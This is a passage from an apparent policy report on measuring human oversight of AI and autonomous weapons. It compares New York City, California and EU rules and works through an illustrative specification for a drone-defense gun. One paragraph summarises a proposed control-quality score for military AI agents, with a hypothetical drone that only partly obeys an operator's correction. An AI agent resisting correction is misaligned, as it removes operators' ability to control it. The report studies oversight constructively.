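The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. The attempt to agree on treaty negotiations failed shortly before 5 a.m. on November 21, after an all-night session. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, attributes the failure to Russian objections. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to both Russia and the United States. Mills (2026), in *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028*, also names Israel as an opponent of a binding treaty.

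The conference instead asked countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026.

The new text also needs consensus, so its drafters have a reason to keep words like "context-appropriate", which governments can accept without agreeing on what the words require. States that want firmer limits could negotiate outside the convention, as others did for antipersonnel mines in the 1990s. Most countries joined the resulting treaty, but the United States and Russia did not.

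## Civilian laws that say how much human involvement counts

New York City, California and the European Union have tried to define how much a person must contribute to a decision that software helps make. Their rules do not bind American weapons programs, but New York's hiring law has been in force since July 2023, long enough to see how companies behave once a vague threshold is defined.

### New York City's definition of "substantially assist"

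Local Law 144 applies to software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" their own discretion in hiring and promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test such software for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least 10 business days before using it. The law does not ban software found to be biased.

"Substantially" is no clearer than "significant", so the city agency that enforces the law defined the phrase. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law covers a tool if the employer uses its score, ranking or recommendation in any of these ways:

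1. as the only factor
2. as one factor among several, with more weight than any other
3. to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's decision

An inspector who has the employer's hiring formula can compare the weights. The agency also addressed a problem like the one Ortega saw in her targeting aid, which hid 37 of 40 objects from the gunner. In one example in the rules, software that only screens résumés at the start needs an audit, even though people later choose whom to hire.

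However, a criterion's weight can be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose an employer bases 40 percent of each candidate's total on a software score and 60 percent on an interview, both out of 100. The law seems not to cover the software, because the interview has more weight. But if the interviewers give everyone between 70 and 80, the interview can separate two candidates' totals by at most 6 points (0.6 × 10). A gap of more than 15 points in the software score separates them by more than that (0.4 × 15 = 6), so the software decides the order of any two candidates that far apart. Conversely, the law covers a tool with 11 percent of the weight if nine other criteria share the rest equally, because each of them has slightly less than 10 percent.

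The definition also handles automation bias badly. A manager who reads the software's ranking first may never form an opinion of her own, so there is nothing for the software to overrule. In practice she relies on the ranking alone, which would bring the tool under the law, but she can truthfully say she also read the résumés.

### A search of 391 employers

For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers and searched the public pages of 391 employers for the audits and notices that the law requires. They searched in October and November 2023, for up to 30 minutes per employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both.

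These numbers do not show that about 95 percent of the employers broke the law. Some may not have used hiring software, or may still have been looking for an auditor. Others could have sent the notice by email, which the students would have missed because they did not apply. An employer may also have decided that its tool did not "substantially assist" anyone. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

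Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. The compliance rate depends on how many of the 267 used a tool that the law covers, which nobody outside the companies knows. If all 14 did, the possible rates are:

| Share of the 267 employers using a covered tool | Share of those employers that posted an audit |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 5 percent |
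| 50 percent | 10 percent |
| 20 percent | 26 percent |
| 10 percent | 52 percent |

Some evidence suggests that employers used their discretion to stay outside the law. Of the 26 that replied to follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered. The lawyer Reid Skibell told Law360 that an employer can "sort of unilaterally opt out" by deciding that the law does not apply. Two employers with identical software can also have different obligations, because coverage depends on how each uses the output. The ship's gun has the same problem under the oversight test in Section 238(g).

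The published audits are not a fair sample either. They report impact ratios, which divide one group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 40 percent of women and 50 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.8, the level below which American regulators traditionally suspect discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many ratios, perhaps most, fall below that level, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A bad result can invite a lawsuit, while the fine for not posting it is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for one violation, so a company's lawyers might well advise it to risk the fine.

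This evidence does not prove that the definition made compliance worse. There is no comparison case in which New York kept the undefined phrase, and under that phrase employers would also have had to judge for themselves whether the law applied. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell students, studied only a few months after the rules took effect. Still, an employer that wants to avoid an audit can work out from a definition based on weights what to change on paper.

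### How the city enforced it

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and identified one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems.

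The auditors found 17 potential problems, and one company could have several, so they did not establish that 17 companies had broken the law. But two public bodies read the same documents and reached very different results. A defined threshold does little good if reviewers don't apply it carefully, and DLA Piper reports that the city's reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

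Enforcement depended on complaints. The enforcing agency received only two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post. When the state's auditors called the city's hotline about hiring software, 75 percent of their calls never reached that agency. Candidates also can hardly complain about a tool if they don't know that an employer used it.

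The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. It has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's early priorities. A demonstration could show how much the software's score affects who gets the job, which a posted audit cannot show.

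### California's three conditions

California's privacy regulator narrowed its initially broad definition. A March 2024 draft by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) covered software whose output was "a key factor" in a human's decision. The final rules, approved in 2025, cover only software that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decisions, meaning that a business uses the output to decide "without human involvement". For significant decisions, such as those about a job, a loan or a home, the business must assess the risks, notify people beforehand, and give them rights to opt out and to get information. Businesses must comply from January 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review, so nobody yet knows how well the definition works.

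Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the three conditions a reviewer must meet for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyze it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Suppose a landlord's software scores rental applicants from 0 to 100 and recommends refusing anyone below 60, and a clerk reviews each recommendation. To interpret a score of 58, the clerk needs to know what it predicts, how often it is wrong, and for which applicants it is least reliable. The landlord could train her with a half-hour video and file a certificate. An inspector could test whether she understands the scores by giving her ten old applications, including some from people with too little credit history for a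 reliable score, and checking whether she notices the problem.

The duty to review and analyze is easy to fake. The clerk could open each file, glance at a bank statement and click "agree", and the records would show that a person had reviewed everything. The landlord could also put only the data that the software used in the file, leaving her no independent way to catch its mistakes. A log of how long she spends on each file would expose cursory reviews but not the lack of independent information. Planted errors, such as another person's unpaid debt in an applicant's record, could expose both.

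A person can have formal authority to overrule software but risk blame for using it. If the landlord blames the clerk whenever a tenant she approved against the software's advice falls behind on rent, but never blames her for refusing a good tenant, she will soon stop disagreeing with low scores. An inspector could ask how often clerks overrule the software and what happened to those who did. A low rate alone would not show whether clerks can safely disagree.

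Several critics told the California Privacy Protection Agency that its definition of human involvement would let businesses avoid the rules with minimal involvement, and some compared this to how employers had avoided New York City's law. Others wanted the rules to require enough time and resources for the review. In *FSOR Appendix B*, a set of replies to public comments, the agency calls its definition a "performance-based standard" and says that a business cannot "self-certify" to avoid the rules. It also says that analyzing the output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources.

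This reply gives an inspector grounds to examine what reviewers do, which is better than relying on a job description. But the agency did not say how much time is necessary. It also rejected a proposal from businesses to require only that reviewers be equipped to analyze outputs when appropriate, rather than review each one.

The human involvement in some of the military failures would not meet California's three conditions. The tactical director in the F-18 case would fail the first, and an officer who gave a Lavender target the alleged 20-second check would fail the second. But the crew that shot down the Tornado might have met all three, because the conditions do not clearly require a business to obtain independent information.

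A landlord who provides real human review falls outside California's rules, much as a closely supervised gun falls outside the definition of AI in Section 238(g). Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* calls human involvement a carve-out. This makes more sense in California because the applicant gets a person who can correct the software, whereas Section 238(g) doesn't ensure that a gun's crew can do the same.

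### The EU's two-person check

The EU's AI Act mostly avoids this problem by first deciding whether a system is "high-risk", based mainly on its use, and then requiring human oversight if it is. Hiring software stays high-risk even if a manager watches it closely. But Article 6 exempts some systems that do not materially influence a decision, so a company could argue about "materially" as New York employers argue about "substantially".

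Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to monitor, interpret and override the system, and to be aware that they may rely on it too much. Oversight should be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article gives no measure for "effectively" or "proportional", but testers can check whether a person is able to override the system.

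People must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state" (text reproduced by activeMind.legal). Software that ranks job applicants can be stopped safely, but C-RAM, the gun that shoots down rockets, can't be while rockets are falling on the base, so a designer would have to decide what its safe state is.

The only number in Article 14 is the minimum of two people who must verify a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. This technology recognizes people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a street camera with a database. The two must check the match separately and have the necessary competence, training and authority. An inspector can count the people who verified a match, but has to judge whether their checks were separate. One of the two may be the person operating the system, according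 to a recital (an explanatory passage) of the Act quoted by Mishcon de Reya.

How much a separate second check helps depends on whether the two checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose each checker misses 10 percent of wrong matches. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1 percent, or 10 out of 1,000. But two people looking at the same blurred photograph are likely to make the same mistake. If the second checker misses 80 percent of the errors that got past the first, 80 out of 1,000 wrong matches get through, only slightly fewer than the 100 that one checker would miss. With the same staff, a second check also halves the time available for each review.

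*Article 14* waives the two-person check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border guards are probably among the main users of face recognition, so the Act's most precise oversight rule may not apply where people need it most.

Article 14 is not yet in force, so nobody can say how well it works. The EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and biometric identification now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, apply from August 2, 2028.

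One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Lawmakers had agreed on "effective" oversight in 2024 but left engineers to work out much of how to measure it.

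The Act would not govern C-RAM in any case, because Article 2 excludes AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If a company sold the same software to an army and a police force, the Act could still apply to the police version.

### Counting computing power

The EU and California also regulate the largest AI models, and set exact numerical thresholds for them. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and requires developers of models above it to report critical safety incidents to the state.

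Developers can estimate in advance which side of the line a model will fall on. A common approximation for the operations needed to train a language model is:

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Unlike Hall and Ortega, two engineers with the same records should get nearly the same answer.

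But computing power is only a proxy for danger, which is what lawmakers care about. A model just below the threshold is not noticeably safer than one just above it, and a developer can improve a small model by training it on a large model's answers. The EU allows for this by letting developers contest the presumption and the European Commission designate models below the threshold.

The threshold also goes out of date quickly. As chips get cheaper, more models exceed it. When EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, very few models were thought to exceed it, but by June 2025 the research institute Epoch AI had identified more than 30. Better training methods also let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. If these methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, after three years a developer could match a 10^25 model with 1.25 ×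 10^24 operations, well below the threshold. The Commission can change the figure, but it would have to do so repeatedly.

Computing power would be a poor threshold for weapons because it doesn't measure whether a system chooses its own targets or whether an operator can stop it. A drone could use an ordinary image classifier to choose its own targets, with no operator able to stop it. Training such a classifier takes perhaps 10^18 or 10^19 operations, at least a million times fewer than the EU's threshold.

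### What carries over to weapons

The most useful lesson from New York is to require a record from anyone who claims a rule does not apply to them. If employers had been required to file a short explanation with the city, Wright and colleagues would have known how many made that claim. Directive 3000.09 already calls for records of exemptions from senior review. If auditors could see all of those records in one place, they could check the exemptions as well as the approvals.

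Secrecy rules out some of the civilian methods. Students cannot search websites for the test results of a classified drone, and publishing an audit might show an enemy how to defeat the weapon. The Pentagon's Inspector General and the GAO can take the Comptroller's role, because they have auditors with security clearances. But fewer outsiders would be able to notice if those auditors were as lenient as New York's reviewers. Military errors are also harder to correct, because a commander cannot reverse a strike the way an employer can reconsider a rejected applicant.

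California's three conditions depend on someone being able to examine each decision. A person can do that with a rental application, but not with a rocket 12 seconds from a base. For C-RAM, the conditions would have to apply to the officer who switches on automatic fire. She would have to understand what the gun will shoot at, have checked where friendly aircraft are, and be able to refuse. Planners who put buildings on a target list have more time, so a two-person check could work there. At Minab, it would have helped only if the second person had looked at something other than the old records.

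Job applicants sometimes try to fool hiring software, but an enemy may also jam communications and exhaust operators with false targets. Tests of military systems therefore have to include decoys, jamming and too many targets at once, because a crew that catches 95 percent of planted errors on a quiet range may catch far fewer under attack. An enemy who knew that operators must have 15 seconds to consider each target could also plan attacks that leave them only 10. The Pentagon could publish the requirement that operators have enough time to refuse, and classify the number of seconds.

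## A worked specification for a drone-defense system

If operators must have enough time to refuse, someone has to decide how many seconds are enough, how busy operators may be, and how many of the machine's errors they must catch. An office could set these thresholds for each system it buys. The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a simple system, so this example uses an imaginary gun that defends a base against drones. All of its values are illustrative.

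### Earlier scales of autonomy

Engineers have graded autonomy since the 1970s. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) described ten levels of sharing a task between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person makes every decision. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options and then recommends one. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it tells the person its choice with plenty of time to stop it, then acts unless stopped. From level 7 upward it acts first, and the requirement to report what it did weakens as the levels rise.

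Levels 5 and 6 roughly match "in the loop" and "on the loop". The scale also has an undefined threshold, since two engineers could disagree about what "plenty of time" means for the same gun.

A working group at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried to replace such descriptions with measurements. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) scores an unmanned system on the difficulty of its mission, the difficulty of its environment and its independence from people. The group used all three because independence alone would wrongly rate a washing machine as highly autonomous, since it runs a whole cycle without help.

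One of their measures of independence is the time an operator spends intervening, divided by the length of the mission. This is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to oversight. If one drone appears during a four-hour watch and the operator spends 30 seconds deciding whether to shoot it down, the ratio is about 0.2 percent. The gun would look almost independent, even though a person approved its only shot. If the operator also kept adjusting the settings, the ratio would be much higher and the gun would look less independent.

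The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) rejected levels of autonomy altogether. After reviewing many Pentagon-funded studies, the board called the levels "counter-productive" because they focused on the computer instead of its collaboration with the operator. They also implied that a vehicle works at one level for a whole mission, when people and computers trade tasks as the mission goes on. According to the board, Sheridan had meant his levels to describe that changing relationship, but others used them as a road map for building machines.

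The board wanted designers to ask who does what in each phase of a mission and at each level of command, how much performance each choice gives up, and how much staff and training it requires. This is a good argument against giving a weapon a single grade. A commander may choose the gun's sector in the morning, an operator may approve its shots at noon, and the gun may fire automatically that night. But an office can still measure what the operator can do in each of those modes.

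The board also told commanders that "all systems are supervised by humans to some degree". If so, an office deciding whether oversight is significant has to ask how much the person can do, because every system has a person involved.

### How long the operator has

The imaginary system has a radar, a computer that identifies hostile drones by fixed rules, a gun and three operators. In approval mode, the gun fires only at drones that an operator has approved. In automatic mode, the gun fires when a drone comes within 500 meters unless an operator stops the gun. Nothing in the system learns, so on a strict reading of Section 238(g), whether it counts as AI can depend on the operators' role.

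Let *R* be the distance at which the radar first sees a drone, *r* the distance by which the gun must engage it, *v* the drone's speed, and *d* the time the system needs to track the drone and display it. The operator's decision time is:

*T* = (*R* − *r*) / *v* − *d*

The radar detects a drone 3,000 meters away, flying toward it at 50 meters per second, and the gun must engage the drone by the time it is 500 meters away. That leaves 50 seconds. Tracking and display take 20 of them, so the operator has 30.

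The speed is realistic. The defense publisher Janes reported that an Iranian exhibition poster listed the Shahed-136 attack drone's speed as 185 kilometers per hour, or about 51 meters per second.

Engineers already do this kind of calculation for collision avoidance. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) describes a camera system that helps drones avoid other aircraft. The system could reliably detect a small drone at 287 meters and a larger one at 525 meters, but the larger one left less time to react (13.1 seconds against 14.4), which implies it was closing twice as fast. A contract that specifies only a detection range therefore doesn't guarantee the operator any particular amount of time to react.

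*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that an operator's ability to intervene is meaningful only if the system leaves enough time to understand the information and decide. Testers can measure how long trained operators need. If the average is 12 seconds per drone, the office could require at least twice that, 24 seconds, to allow for slow decisions and second thoughts. The gun would pass because it leaves operators 30 seconds, but it would fail against drones flying at 60 meters per second, which would leave them less than 22.

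The operator gets the 30 seconds only if the gun holds fire until the drone is 500 meters away. If it fired at 1,500 meters, she would have 10 seconds, which is less than an average decision takes. But a drone that survives the first burst at 500 meters reaches the base 10 seconds later, and the gun may not get another good shot. An office that requires decision time is giving up some firepower and should know how much.

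### How many drones each operator can handle

A common measure of workload is utilization, the share of time that an operator is busy. If *λ* drones arrive per minute, each decision takes *s* minutes and *n* operators share the work, utilization is:

*U* = *λs* / *n*

Ten drones a minute, at 12 seconds each, would create two minutes of work every minute, which is twice what one operator can handle. Two operators would be busy 100 percent of the time, and three would be busy 67 percent of the time.

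Several experiments suggest a limit of about 70 percent. *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization* (Lee, Kolling and Lewis) cites an air traffic simulation in which delays grew quickly between 65 and 75 percent, and a study in which people redirecting cruise missiles performed significantly worse above 70 percent. *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) reports a test with 74 participants in which unmanned vehicles waited longer for attention when their operators were busier.

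However, an office could defend a limit of 60 or 75 percent just as well as 70 percent. Lee and colleagues gave 28 people from a university a simplified air traffic task and found that errors rose steadily with utilization. Their fitted error rate rose from about 28 percent when operators were busy a third of the time to about 36 percent when they were busy 90 percent of the time.

Averages can also hide dangerous moments. Lee and colleagues point out that an operator who works for 14 minutes without a pause and then rests for six has a utilization of 70 percent. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) treats the operator as a server with a queue, because people can solve only one complex problem at a time. When several problems arrive together, all but one have to wait.

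A drone does not wait. In 30 seconds, an operator who needs 12 seconds per decision can finish two. The number of drones that *n* operators can judge if all of them arrive at once is:

*K* = *n* × ⌊*T* / *s*⌋

The brackets mean "round down", and *T* and *s* are both in seconds. Three operators can judge six drones. If ten arrive together, four will reach 500 meters before anyone judges them, although the average for that minute is still a comfortable 67 percent. The base would need five operators to judge all ten.

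Hiring is not the only way to raise the number:

| Change to the system | Decision time | Drones that three operators can judge at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 seconds | 6 |
| Tracking and display take 10 seconds instead of 20 | 40 seconds | 9 |
| Radar sees drones at 4,000 meters | 50 seconds | 12 |
| Both improvements | 60 seconds | 15 |
| No improvement, and drones fly at 100 meters per second | 5 seconds | 0 |

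An extra kilometer of radar range helps as much as three more operators. Faster tracking software also helps, so automating one part of the job can give people more control over another.

### Whether operators notice mistakes

Operators may approve whatever the computer proposes even when they have enough time. Engineers seldom write requirements about this. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) sorts 361 requirements for people and robots working together, and only nine concern monitoring how well the person performs.

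Testers could make the gun's computer label a friendly helicopter, a flock of birds or a television crew's drone as hostile, and count how often operators refuse to fire. As in Ortega's tests of her targeting aid, if operators catch all of 59 planted errors, testers can be 95 percent confident that the catch rate is at least 95 percent.

The test is hard on good crews:

| Share of errors the crew really catches | Chance of catching all 59 |
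|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.2 percent |
| 95 percent | 5 percent |
| 99 percent | 55 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 94 percent |

A crew that catches 99 percent of errors would fail this test almost half the time. If the office can run 93 trials, it can allow one miss and keep the same confidence, and that crew's chance of passing rises to about 76 percent. The office has to choose between the two designs before the test begins, because extending the test only after a crew has missed an error gives the crew a second chance that the calculation did not include.

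Operators who refused every target would get a perfect score but leave the base undefended. Testers therefore also need to include real attackers, for example another 59 that the crew must approve in time, and run the trials during simulated raids.

### The remaining requirements

*Stop time* is how long the gun takes to cease fire after an operator presses the halt button. If the stop time is two seconds, the operator in automatic mode has 28 seconds to decide instead of 30. The halt signal must also reach the gun. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), which proposes a score for human control of cyber weapons, gives half marks for an abort command that depends on a channel that may be unavailable. Testers should press the button while someone jams the base's network.

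*Independent information* could come from a camera, and from flight plans that the gun's computer doesn't use. The camera in *Demonstrating ViSafe* could reliably detect an aircraft only out to about 163 times the aircraft's frontal size, so at 3,000 meters it could reliably detect only aircraft at least about 18 meters across. The base would need a much longer lens to detect a small drone at that distance, and even that might show nothing in fog. The operator's decision time should start when she can see both the radar track and the camera image, so on a foggy night it may never start.

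*Records* should include the time each drone appeared on the display, what the operator could see, what she decided and the time the gun fired. The Senate committee's bill would also require records.

*Limits on area and duration* let a commander exercise judgment before an attack. The gun might be allowed to fire automatically only over the sea and for 30 minutes at a time, after which it returns to approval mode unless the commander renews automatic fire.

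### The specification

The office can now write down what the gun and its crew must do and how testers will check it:

| Measure | Requirement (all values illustrative) | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | At least 24 seconds between a complete display and the last moment when a refusal works | Fly target drones at 50 meters per second and read the times from the log |
| Workload | Operators busy for no more than 70 percent of any minute, with no more than two undecided drones each | Simulate raids of ten drones a minute, with six arriving at once |
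| Error-catching | All 59 planted errors refused, and all 59 real attackers approved in time | Mix both into simulated raids without warning the crew |
| Stop time | No shot more than two seconds after an operator presses halt | Press halt at random moments during live fire, with and without jamming |
| Independent information | A camera image and flight plans that the gun's computer did not use | Make the computer mislabel a target and check that the other sources stay correct |
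| Records | Times, displays and decisions for every drone | Ask an officer who was absent to reconstruct a raid |
| Area and duration | Automatic fire only in the approved sector, for 30 minutes | Fly a target outside the sector, and leave automatic mode on past the limit |

In automatic mode, "refused" means that the operator halts the gun in time, and "approved" means that she lets it fire.

The office should put this table in the contract and the program's test strategy, not in the supplemental documents where Lugo and Davis found most of the Pentagon's controls on human oversight.

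It also needs a rule for what happens when a mode fails:

1. Until a mode has passed every test, the office treats it as working without significant human oversight.
2. A mode that fails one requirement fails as a whole.
3. If operators can switch on a failed mode, the office classifies the whole system as AI under the oversight test of Section 238(g). To avoid this, it must lock the mode so that nobody in the field can use it.
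4. A commander may use a failed mode only under conditions that a named official has approved in writing.
5. The tests are compulsory whether or not the system counts as AI.

The first three points settle how this gun is classified, since a drone attack surely counts as "varying and unpredictable circumstances". They also put the burden of proof on the office. Hall called his gunners' oversight significant because they approved every shot, but he would have to produce the test results before making that claim.

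Points 4 and 5 deal with adequacy. They would still apply if the manufacturer added a neural network to tell drones from birds, which would make the gun count as AI no matter how well its crew performed. They also remove the incentive to seat an operator at the console just to avoid testing. If the gun failed on stop time, it could lose its exemption from senior review under Directive 3000.09.

### Why one failure is enough

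Averaging the scores would give a higher rating than using the lower one. Huang and colleagues thought weighted averages would often be adequate, but they recommended the lower score where one ability depends on another. For example, a vehicle that perceives its surroundings badly cannot carry out complicated tactics, however good its planning software is.

Having 30 seconds to intervene doesn't help an operator whose halt button is broken. The score in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* has five components, and the ability to override the weapon has the largest weight, 0.30. If the weights add up to one, a weapon that nobody can stop could still score 0.70. The paper acknowledges that its search found no published study of how much weight each component should have.

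*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a live "Control Quality Score" for military AI agents. The score equals the lowest of six measures, such as whether an agent really changes its behavior when an operator corrects it, so it needs no weights. As the score falls, the agents have less freedom to act. In a hypothetical mission, an enemy feeds false sensor data to eight surveillance drones, and one drone then only partly obeys a correction. The score drops from 0.92 to 0.58, and the drones may take only reversible actions until the commander has fixed the problem.

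That restriction works for drones watching a river crossing. But shooting down a drone is irreversible, so the same restriction would stop a gun from firing in the middle of an attack. For the base, it is safer to decide beforehand what the crew may do when oversight fails.

### A mass attack

Iran has sent large numbers of drones at once to exhaust defenses. CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136* reports that Iran used thousands of them in its 2026 campaign to overwhelm air defenses, especially along the Persian Gulf coast, and that its targets included American bases in the Gulf states.

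If 18 drones approach the imaginary base together, its three operators can judge only six before the other 12 reach 500 meters. In approval mode, the gun does not fire at those 12. If they are Shahed-136s, each carries a warhead of about 50 kilograms, according to the poster that Janes described. In automatic mode, the gun fires at all 12, including any friendly aircraft that the computer has mistaken for a drone.

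The operators could also approve all 18 in time by spending five seconds on each. The log would then contain a human decision for every shot, and anyone who checked only approvals would conclude that oversight had been perfect. The problem is visible under the workload requirement, because each operator has six undecided drones instead of two.

Both modes are now below the threshold, but the commander still has to choose one. Automatic fire is probably the better choice if no friendly aircraft are nearby, which the commander can check once for the whole sector. That is much more realistic than asking three people to judge 18 drones. The named official could have approved automatic fire in advance for this situation, provided that more than six undecided drones are in range, friendly aircraft have left the sector and the mode switches off after ten minutes.

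The office would have known from the start that the gun might operate this way, so under the third point of its rule, it would have classified the gun as AI before fielding it. Nobody has to reconsider the label during a raid. The quality of oversight falls during the raid, and the log records when it fell and who switched the mode.

Nine operators could judge all 18 drones, but the base would have to staff nine consoles day and night for an attack that may never come. There is also strong pressure to automate. *Countering the Swarm* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concludes that the Pentagon's counter-drone efforts have lacked scale and urgency. Its recommendations include more automation in decision-making, according to The Washington Times (2025).

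*Meaningful Human Command* calls it paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then restrict them by requiring human control. The criticism is fair for the 12 undecided drones, since a strict approval rule would defeat the purpose of the gun. It is weaker on an ordinary day, when one unidentified aircraft approaches and the operator has 30 seconds to identify it as a medical helicopter.

### Gaming and secrecy

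People who have to meet a number look for the easiest way to do so. An office could start the clock when the radar detects a drone, before the operator can see anything, and report 50 seconds of decision time instead of 30. It could train crews on the same 59 false targets that testers will use. Or it could repeat the test until a crew passes. A crew that catches only 95 percent of errors has about a 5 percent chance of passing a single test, but a 39 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

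Outside testers can prevent much of this gaming by choosing new false targets and counting every attempt. Some apparent gaming is welcome. If an office trains its crews to recognize helicopters because the test includes them, the crews get better at it. Vague words are also easier to game than numbers. Hall satisfied "significant human oversight" with one sentence in a program description, but an office would have to falsify logs or rig trials to cheat on this specification, and auditors can discover both.

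The table would also help an enemy, which would send seven drones if it knew that three operators can judge only six. Even if the Pentagon classifies the values, an enemy may be able to work some of them out by sending four drones one night, six the next and eight the night after, and watching when the gun starts firing faster or at decoys. If automatic mode always came on at the seventh drone, the enemy would soon learn that threshold. The commander should therefore have discretion over when to use the mode within the approved conditions.

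Keeping the numbers secret cannot hide the basic weakness. Iran did not need the Pentagon's test results to know that enough drones can overwhelm a defense. Publishing a limit does the most harm when the limit is unusual or easy to exploit, such as a camera's failure in light fog.

### Who sets the values

The American objection that weapons and missions differ too much for one fixed standard also applies to these numbers. A minimum of 24 seconds would rule out any defense against a rocket 12 seconds away. On the scale in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, a system gets the full score for time only if people have hours or more to react, so every air defense gun would score close to zero.

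Policy could instead fix the measures and have a named official set and record their values for each mission. The NIST group similarly designed its framework as a general set of measures that each program adapts. Sahoo divides the task further. The agency that buys a system sets the pass mark for how well the system must interpret instructions, and the commander limits how much irreversible action the system may take before it must get permission again.

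One risk is that the official will choose values the weapon already meets. An official under pressure to field the gun could set the minimum decision time at four seconds, and the signed specification would then constrain the weapon no more than the statute does. But a recorded figure of four seconds is easier to challenge than the word "significant", because an auditor could compare it with the trial results, which show that operators need 12 seconds, and ask for an explanation.

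Policy can make this harder by tying the values to evidence. It could forbid any minimum decision time shorter than trained operators take in trials. If a mission doesn't allow that much time, the official could still approve the weapon but would have to record that it will operate without significant human oversight. This would apply to the rocket defense, whose safety would depend on decisions people make before the attack.

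The official could instead try to shorten the decision. Operators who only had to glance at a radar symbol might need three seconds, so a six-second minimum would seem ample. But they would probably miss more of the planted helicopters, and the gun would fail on error-catching.

The decision authority could set these values before the test begins, with advice from testers and the people who will operate the gun. The program manager should not set them, because a strict value can delay the program. The base commander could later make the values stricter, for example by requiring 40 seconds on days when many civilian aircraft are nearby, but would need the decision authority's written approval to relax them.

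The values also need an expiry date. If the enemy buys drones that fly at 80 meters per second, the operator will have about 11 seconds instead of 30, and last year's passing result will no longer apply to the gun the crew is using.
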